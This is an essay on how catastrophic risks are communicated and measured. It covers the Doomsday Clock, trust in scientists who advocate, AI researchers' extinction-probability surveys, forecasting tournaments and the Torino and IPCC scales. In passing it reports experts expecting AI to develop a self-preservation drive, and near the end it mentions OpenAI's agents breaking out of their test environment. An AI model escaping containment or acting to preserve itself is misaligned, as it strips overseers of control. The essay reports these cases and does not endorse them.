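Some people worry that decades of warnings do harm as well as failing to prompt action. *The Doomsday Clock's Advance Toward Destruction Mirrors a Decline in Our Well-Being* (Smaglik, 2025) seemed to confirm this, reporting that more Americans died of Alzheimer's disease, suicide, accidents, and alcohol and drug abuse as the Doomsday Clock moved towards midnight.

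The Clock has moved almost steadily toward midnight since 1991, so anything else that has risen steadily since then will appear to follow it. Deaths from Alzheimer's disease have risen largely because more people live long enough to get it, and drug deaths rose with the spread of opioids. The same study also found that deaths from HIV, diabetes and some cancers fell as the Clock moved forward. Treating these correlations as causal would mean crediting the Clock with those declines too, even though people with HIV live longer because they have better drugs.

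Even if the connection is real, the Clock may not be the cause. The board moves the hand in response to wars and political turmoil, which could harm people's health even without an announcement. A better test would look for a change in the weeks after each announcement and compare years when the hand moved with years when it didn't. Better still, researchers could show the Clock to some people at random and measure their anxiety. Samuel Justin Sinclair, one of the researchers, rightly called the study a first step with "inherent limitations", but the headlines were less careful.

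### What scientists lose by taking sides

A scientist who goes beyond warning of a risk and recommends action starts to look like a campaigner, and many scientists fear that they will lose the public's trust this way. The evidence is more encouraging than they might expect, but only up to a point.

John Kotcher and colleagues (2017) showed 1,235 Americans a Facebook post by an invented climate scientist. In some versions he only reported a finding about carbon dioxide. In others he described the risks, called for action in general terms, or supported a particular policy. People found him about as credible when he called for limits on emissions from coal power plants as when he only reported the finding, and their trust in climate scientists as a group didn't fall either. Only a post in favour of building more nuclear power stations made him less credible. His credibility seems to have depended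 more on what he recommended than on whether he made a recommendation.

People may judge an organization more harshly after years of campaigning than they judge a stranger after a single post. But people in many countries say they accept advocacy by scientists. Viktoria Cologna and colleagues (2025) surveyed almost 72,000 people in 68 countries and found moderately high trust in scientists, averaging 3.6 on a scale from 1 to 5. About half wanted scientists to be more involved in making policy, and only 23 per cent thought scientists should not actively advocate for specific policies. The most common doubt was whether scientists pay attention to other people's views, which only 42 per cent thought they did.

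Endorsing a political candidate, however, can reduce trust. The scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president in October 2020. In an experiment with about 4,000 Americans the following summer, Floyd Zhang told some of them about the endorsement and offered all of them articles on COVID-19 from several sources. Trump supporters who were told about the endorsement trusted *Nature* much less than those who weren't, and trusted American scientists in general slightly less. Their requests for *Nature*'s articles on vaccines were also lower by more than a third. Biden supporters hardly changed their view of the journal, and there was little sign that the endorsement changed anyone's view of the candidates.

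Among the people in Zhang's study, *Nature* therefore lost trust and persuaded almost no one. The journal's editors replied that they would still speak out when they thought an election called for it, which they can defend as a matter of conscience but not as a way to persuade voters.

### Should a warning name the people responsible?

The Doomsday Clock statement of January 2026 falls somewhere between the invented scientist's post and *Nature*'s endorsement in how political it is. The board didn't tell anyone how to vote, but it accused the Trump administration of "relentlessly gutting national efforts to combat climate change" and deplored the rapid decline of America's public health system.

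The board criticized Russia and China along with the United States. It also described Trump's early efforts to end the war in Ukraine, and his suggestion that the great powers might "denuclearize", as a glimmer of hope, though few people who saw only the headlines would have known either point.

There is a good case for warnings that name the governments and decisions that raise the risk. If a government's decision has made a disaster more likely, a warning that leaves it out is less accurate, and every leader can ignore a complaint about "world leaders" in general. Claims about specific decisions are also easier to check than claims about a general decline in responsibility. Kotcher's experiment suggests that scientists can criticize policies without losing much trust.

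The case against starts from Zhang's study, in which the people who lost trust were supporters of the candidate *Nature* had opposed. In January 2026 that group supported the people running the US government, so the board risked losing the part of the American public with the most influence over the decisions it wanted to change. The distrust may also spread to other subjects, so that a Republican who dismisses the Clock because of the board's statements on climate policy also dismisses those on pathogens.

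Scientists who warn about AI have more to lose than those who warn about the climate, because they still have an audience in both parties. In the Politico poll, 60 per cent of people who had voted for Trump in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, compared with 70 per cent of those who had voted for Kamala Harris. These Trump voters hold this view even though Trump has played the danger down, but they may give it up if it comes to seem like a view that only Democrats hold. So far the partisan gap has grown because liberals became more worried, not because conservatives became less worried.

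The public can also separate a warning from its opinion of the person who gives it. About half of respondents to the Politico poll thought that AI leaders sincerely believed their own warnings, while 26 per cent thought the warnings were marketing. In a Quinnipiac poll two weeks later, 74 per cent said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so many people must distrust these leaders but think their warnings are sincere.

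On balance the board was right to name specific decisions, but it could have dropped some of the rhetoric without losing anything. It could have asked Congress to pay for cuts in fossil fuel use without mentioning "President Trump's war on renewable energy", and a Republican senator would have found it a little easier to agree. The board could test any such sentence by asking whether it would have used the same words about a president its members liked.

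## Would probabilities or graded scales hold up better?

Nobody can show that "85 seconds to midnight" is wrong, because the Doomsday Clock's seconds don't measure a defined quantity. An expert who gives a defined disaster a 5 per cent chance of happening by a certain date is easier to challenge, since other people can ask where the number came from and try to compare such forecasts with what happens. Astronomers and climate scientists have published judgements of this kind for decades. AI researchers have begun to do the same, but so far their numbers are hard to check.

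### Asking thousands of AI researchers

The best-known figures come from a series of surveys led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts. For the October 2023 survey, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues emailed about 18,500 researchers who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues, and offered them $50 each. They kept the invitation vague so that it wouldn't mainly attract people worried about AI. Fifteen per cent replied, or 2,778 researchers.

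Each researcher got one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random:

| What the question asked about | People | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same outcome, because humans can't control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI causing the same outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

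The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high figures. A journalist could therefore report the same answers as either 5 per cent (the median) or 16 per cent (the mean).

Researchers gave extinction through loss of control a higher probability than extinction from AI for any reason. These answers are inconsistent, because loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction. Researchers perhaps gave the higher answer because the question about losing control described how the disaster would happen and so made it easier to imagine.

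Wording made a much bigger difference elsewhere in the survey. Researchers gave even odds that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about every occupation, the date moved to 2116, although an occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed almost a million-fold depending on how the question was asked. The estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of rare events, such as a fatal lightning strike.

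Some critics suspect that the survey reflects the worries of the people behind it. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* discusses the survey alongside effective altruism's growing focus on AI as an existential threat. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies that only about 10 per cent of respondents had a particular interest in the effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought little about the subject also gave a median of 5 per cent.

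This is a good defence against the charge of bias, but it raises another doubt. If researchers who have barely considered the question give the same answer as everyone else, the 5 per cent probably doesn't come from anything they learned by building AI. Grace herself says the figures are rough guesses. She thinks they are still useful because people used to claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and the survey shows this is false.

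Researchers who think extinction is possible may still worry more about other things. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" It concludes that they mostly aren't concerned about this threat. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent and still name misinformation as her main worry. Many voters likewise expect extinction but rank the economy higher.

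AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 Grace still described the results as "coming soon". *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In the 2023 survey, only 35 per cent said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 38 per cent said faster progress would. The two surveys used different questions, so the difference in results is only weak evidence that researchers have changed their minds.

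### Why the experts disagree

Experts' estimates of "P(doom)", the AI industry's nickname for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, range from about zero (Yann LeCun) to 99 per cent (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts to find out why the estimates differ, in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*

The experts' answers fell into two clusters. Some see AI as a tool that people can always switch off, and they tend to think others overstate the risks. The rest expect advanced AI to behave more like an agent and to develop a drive to preserve itself. A single probability hides this disagreement, because two people can agree about everything current models can do and still disagree about what kind of thing a much more capable model would be.

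The least worried experts also knew the least about AI safety research. Of the whole sample, 63 per cent had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the term for Omohundro's idea that almost any goal gives an AI reason to gain resources. Field concludes that safety researchers should explain their basic concepts better. That may be right, but people who are already worried are more likely to read about safety, so the figures don't show that reading makes people worry.

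The sample was small, and only about 10 per cent of the people Field contacted replied. Some of the answers are also hard to reconcile. About 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 42 per cent agreed that human-level AI is too far away to be worth worrying about, so at least 19 per cent must have agreed with both.

### Specialists against superforecasters

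Knowing a lot about AI doesn't make someone good at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how people make predictions, therefore brought two kinds of expert together in 2022. Its *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 89 were specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and 80 were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on short-range questions about world events. Over four months they made forecasts, explained their reasons and tried to persuade one another, with rewards for accuracy and for arguments that made others more accurate.

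The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent, about an eighth as high. The two groups argued for months but moved little closer to agreement.

In a follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute chose 22 people who disagreed especially strongly. The worried group, all of them specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. The two groups then looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. Few people who give warnings do this, though it would let others see whether they respond to evidence.

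### Keeping score

Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they call 20 per cent likely happen about 20 per cent of the time. The Brier score measures accuracy more fully. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event as 1 and a non-event as 0. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

Suppose three people forecast whether it will rain on each of ten days, and it rains on two of them:

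| Forecaster | Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20% every day | 0.16 |
| Ben | 90% on the two wet days, 10% on the others | 0.01 |
| Cal | 0% every day | 0.20 |

Ana is perfectly calibrated, but she can't tell a wet day from a dry one. Ben isn't perfectly calibrated, since it never rained on his 10 per cent days, but he is far more useful. Cal scores only slightly worse than Ana, even though he never warned anyone. When an event is rare, someone who always says it won't happen scores well until it happens.

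By September 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and specialists answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. Both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat either of two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend.

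Both groups underestimated AI. They had forecast how well AI would do on three tests and when it would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. On average, specialists had given a 25 per cent chance to what happened, and superforecasters 10 per cent. AI won the medal in July 2025, an outcome that specialists had thought 8.6 per cent likely and superforecasters 2.3 per cent. On that question alone, their Brier scores would be about 0.84 and 0.95, close to the worst possible score of 1.

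The specialists' better forecasts on AI may not be a good reason to trust them about extinction too, because they may have done better partly by expecting fast progress in general. They overestimated progress in climate technology, and by more than the superforecasters did. They expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024. The superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million.

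### Why a good record helps so little

In the tournament, people who did well on the short-range questions were no more or less worried about extinction than people who did badly. The Forecasting Research Institute concludes that short-range accuracy is so far only limited evidence about whose long-range estimates to believe.

One reason is that the questions require different knowledge. A forecaster can be right about how quickly AI will master mathematics and wrong about whether a very capable AI would turn on people, or whether governments could stop it. The scored questions were also about events a few years away, and people's errors may grow as they look further ahead.

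Even waiting until 2100 wouldn't settle which group forecast better. If humanity survived, the evidence would favour the superforecasters over the specialists by only 1.03 to 1, and both groups would get nearly perfect Brier scores.

Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, goes further and calls P(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". Shendruk argues that experts' guesses are no better than anyone else's, and that combining them only turns many baseless numbers into one. But on the tournament's short-range questions, experts clearly beat the public, and the median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's. For extinction, nobody has shown that either expertise or averaging helps.

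### What the newer panels have found

The Forecasting Research Institute now questions a standing group of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public several times a year. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a round held in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 an event driven by AI would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters gave the highest figure, 70 per cent, and the public the lowest, 35 per cent.

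The panel also estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than a tenth of the world's people die within five years. The median expert put it at 10 per cent by 2100 if AI advances rapidly up to 2030, and at 2 per cent if it advances slowly. With conditional forecasts like these, people know in advance how to revise their estimates. Someone who thinks rapid and slow progress equally likely would start at 6 per cent, then move towards 10 or 2 as it becomes clear which is happening.

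An exact definition can still lead to awkward results. The panel gave even odds that the US, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models. Most people would probably call it the kind of event the question was about, but a question can't test forecasters if its terms change after the fact.

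Other experts have given much more pessimistic answers to a looser question. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They thought 18 of the risks each had more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual. If these risks were independent, the chance of at least one such outcome would be above 85 per cent. The risks overlap, so the actual figure would be lower, but it would still be hard to reconcile with the panel's estimate of at most a one in four chance of a major harmful event by 2031.

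This is partly because the 272 experts counted gradual harms such as unemployment, while the panel was thinking of a single event. Their examples of a catastrophe were more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion, which are very different disasters.

Individual experts' figures are harder still to compare:

| Who | What might happen | By when | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No limit | 5% (median) |
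| AI specialists, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 3% (median) |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| AI experts, 2026 | AI catastrophe killing over a tenth of people, if progress is rapid | 2100 | 10% (median) |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI | Extinction | Not stated | About 50% |
| Marcus Williams of OpenAI | Extinction, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | Three years | 70% |

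The figures for Irving and Williams come from *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Williams's number is the most alarming in the table and the easiest to test, provided that governments don't regulate AI and companies don't slow down. His forecast assumes neither will happen, so if either does, nobody can say whether he was right.

Averages can also hide wide disagreement about much simpler questions. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of experts in a 2025 survey gave AI an 81 per cent chance of solving, by 2040, one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. Another quarter gave it only 30 per cent. The researchers surveyed in 2023 had expected AI to need about 27 years for a problem of that kind, but an OpenAI model solved the Navier-Stokes problem within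 about three.

### The asteroid that might have hit

Astronomers have a better way to issue warnings, partly because they handled one badly in March 1998. They announced that the asteroid 1997 XF11 would pass very close to the Earth in 2028 and that they could not rule out an impact. Newspapers around the world ran the story. A day later, other astronomers used old photographs to show that the asteroid would miss by a wide margin, and many people asked why nobody had checked first.

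The following year, astronomers adopted the Torino scale, devised by Richard Binzel of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It combines the chance of an impact with the energy the asteroid would release:

| Level | What it means |
|---|---|
| 0 | No hazard: almost no chance of impact, or too small to do damage |
| 1 | A routine discovery that needs no public attention |
| 2 | A fairly close pass that astronomers should follow |
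| 3 | At least a 1% chance of an impact that could cause local destruction |
| 4 | At least a 1% chance of an impact that could devastate a region |
| 5–7 | A serious but still uncertain threat, up to global catastrophe |
| 8–10 | A certain collision, with local, regional or global effects |

The descriptions of levels 1 to 4 also say that new observations will probably bring the asteroid back to level 0. Anyone who reads the warning therefore learns that astronomers expect to withdraw it.

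They had to do this in early 2025. Astronomers using a telescope in Chile had discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 the previous December, and calculations showed it might hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. It was about 40 to 90 metres wide, big enough to destroy a city. In late January the chance of impact passed 1 per cent, which put the asteroid at level 3. On 18 February NASA's estimate reached 3.1 per cent, the highest it had ever recorded for an asteroid of that size or larger. Within a week the estimate had fallen to about 0.004 per cent, and the asteroid was back at level 0.

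The rise and fall is what usually happens when measurements improve, though it may look as if astronomers changed their minds. Suppose they know only that the asteroid will cross a line 1,275,000 kilometres long, and that every point on it is equally likely. The Earth is about 12,750 kilometres wide, so if it lies on that line the chance of a hit is 1 per cent. Better measurements might shorten the line to 425,000 kilometres. If the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3 per cent, although the asteroid hasn't changed course. If the line shortens a little more, the Earth will usually no longer be on it, and the chance drops to almost nothing. Astronomers at NASA and the European Space Agency explained this while the number was still rising.

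There was no obvious backlash when astronomers withdrew the warning, although that is weaker evidence than a survey of public trust. The warning concerned one asteroid on one date, so everyone could tell when the danger had passed. Separate teams in the United States and Europe made their own calculations from public observations. Astronomers had also said from the start that the asteroid would probably miss. A 3 per cent warning should come to nothing 97 times in 100, so withdrawing this one didn't make them look wrong.

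The astronomers also had some advantages that AI researchers lack. Their warning lasted only a few weeks, and the public didn't have to do anything about it. No industry lost money, so no company had a financial reason to fight the warning. If governments had spent billions on a spacecraft to deflect 2024 YR4 and then learned that it would miss, the reaction might have been less relaxed.

### Words with fixed meanings

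Climate scientists' problem is closer to that of AI researchers, because they can't wait for a single event on a known date to test their forecasts. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, deals with this by tying ordinary words to fixed ranges of probability. "Likely" means at least 66 per cent, "very likely" at least 90 per cent and "extremely likely" at least 95 per cent. The panel rates confidence separately, from very low to very high, based on how good the evidence is and how far experts agree.

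A separate confidence scale is useful because a probability doesn't show how much evidence supports it. A forecaster might say 50 per cent after years of study or because she has no idea. A statement on AI could give a probability of extinction and add that confidence in that figure is very low.

Fixed words also let readers follow a judgement over time. The IPCC called it "likely" in 2001 that people had caused most of the recent warming, "very likely" in 2007 and "extremely likely" in 2013. In 2021 it called human influence on the climate "unequivocal". It has also weakened its judgements, which makes its stronger conclusions easier to believe. In 2013 it judged that its earlier conclusions about a worldwide increase in drought had probably been overstated.

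The method has weaknesses. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues found in 2009 that many people took "very likely" to mean much less than 90 per cent, even when they could look up the definition. People did better when the number appeared next to the word, much as students in the road-salting experiment did better when they saw the chance of a freeze. Governments also approve the summary of each report line by line, which makes the text hard for them to disown later but gives oil-exporting countries a say in the wording.

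### An IPCC for AI?

The closest equivalent for AI is the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned after the 2023 Bletchley summit. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and about 100 experts contribute. About 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations nominated its advisory panel, but the writers have the final say on the text. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Two short updates came out between them because the technology was changing so fast.

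Neither edition gives a probability of extinction. According to Davila Montenegro, the 2026 edition reports that experts disagree widely about how likely people are to lose control of AI, and that the evidence has important gaps. It also says that preparations may have to begin before the evidence is complete.

This is probably an accurate account of what experts know, and it covers fraud and unreliable systems as well as extinction. But the report has no fixed scale like the IPCC's, so readers can't easily tell whether the danger of losing control grew between the two editions. The writers could add one by stating each year, in the same words, how confident they are that current models can evade human control, and what evidence would make them less confident. A yearly report would still fall behind events. The 2026 edition appeared five months before OpenAI's agents broke out of their test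 environment.

IMD, a business school in Switzerland, chose a simpler design. In September 2024 it launched an AI Safety Clock at 29 minutes to midnight, where midnight stands for uncontrolled artificial general intelligence. Its researchers follow more than a thousand websites and several thousand news feeds. They judge how sophisticated AI is, how independently it can act and how much it can affect the physical world, and they take regulation into account. In the clock's first year, IMD moved the hand three times, each time closer to midnight, to 26, 24 and then 20 minutes.

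IMD's clock has a narrower subject than the Doomsday Clock, and its keepers name the factors they consider. But it shares the Doomsday Clock's main fault, the lack of a published rule for turning factors into minutes, so outsiders can't work out why a new model moves the clock two minutes rather than four. Because the method relies partly on news, it may reflect excitement about AI as well as danger from it.

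### What precision loses in reach

The expert panel's most important finding, a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe if AI advances rapidly, is hard to repeat correctly. A headline writer would probably shorten it to "Experts see 10% risk of AI catastrophe", which leaves out the condition, the date and the definition. Jacob Coxon's warning about the end of the decade was short enough to repeat in full, which probably helped it spread.

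Even specialists can misinterpret a forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what share of the panel's members would later say that AI had advanced rapidly by 2030. The average answer was 23 per cent, but the institute reported it as the probability of rapid progress. It corrected the wording after readers objected, according to a comment under its *Introducing LEAP*. Published records should be corrected in this way, but very few people who saw the original figure would have seen the correction.

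The table below compares the main instruments. "Published record" means outsiders can look up past judgements and check them against events. "Independence" means the people responsible have little to gain from a particular answer.

| Instrument | Defined event | Stated probability | Rule for moving down | Published record | Independence | Easy to understand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torino scale | Yes | Yes, published alongside | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
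| IPCC language | Mostly | Yes, as ranges | Partly | Yes | Partly; governments approve summaries | Partly |
| Forecasting panels | Yes | Yes | Partly; some forecasts are conditional | Yes, for short-range questions | Mostly | Partly |
| AI Impacts survey | Partly; mixes extinction and disempowerment | Yes | No, but repeats its questions | Partly | Partly; many respondents work on AI | Partly |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Partly | No | No | Partly | Mostly | Partly |
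| AI Safety Clock | Partly | No | No | Partly; settings only | Mostly | Yes |
| Doomsday Clock | No | No | No | Partly; settings and reasons | Partly; the board also campaigns | Yes, but easy to misread |
| 2023 sentence on extinction | Partly; no date | No | No | No | Partly; company heads signed | Yes |

The Torino scale holds up best because astronomers can measure an orbit. AI researchers have no comparable measurement, and presenting their warnings differently would not give them one. They could still adopt astronomers' most useful practice, publishing with each warning the evidence that would lead them to withdraw it.
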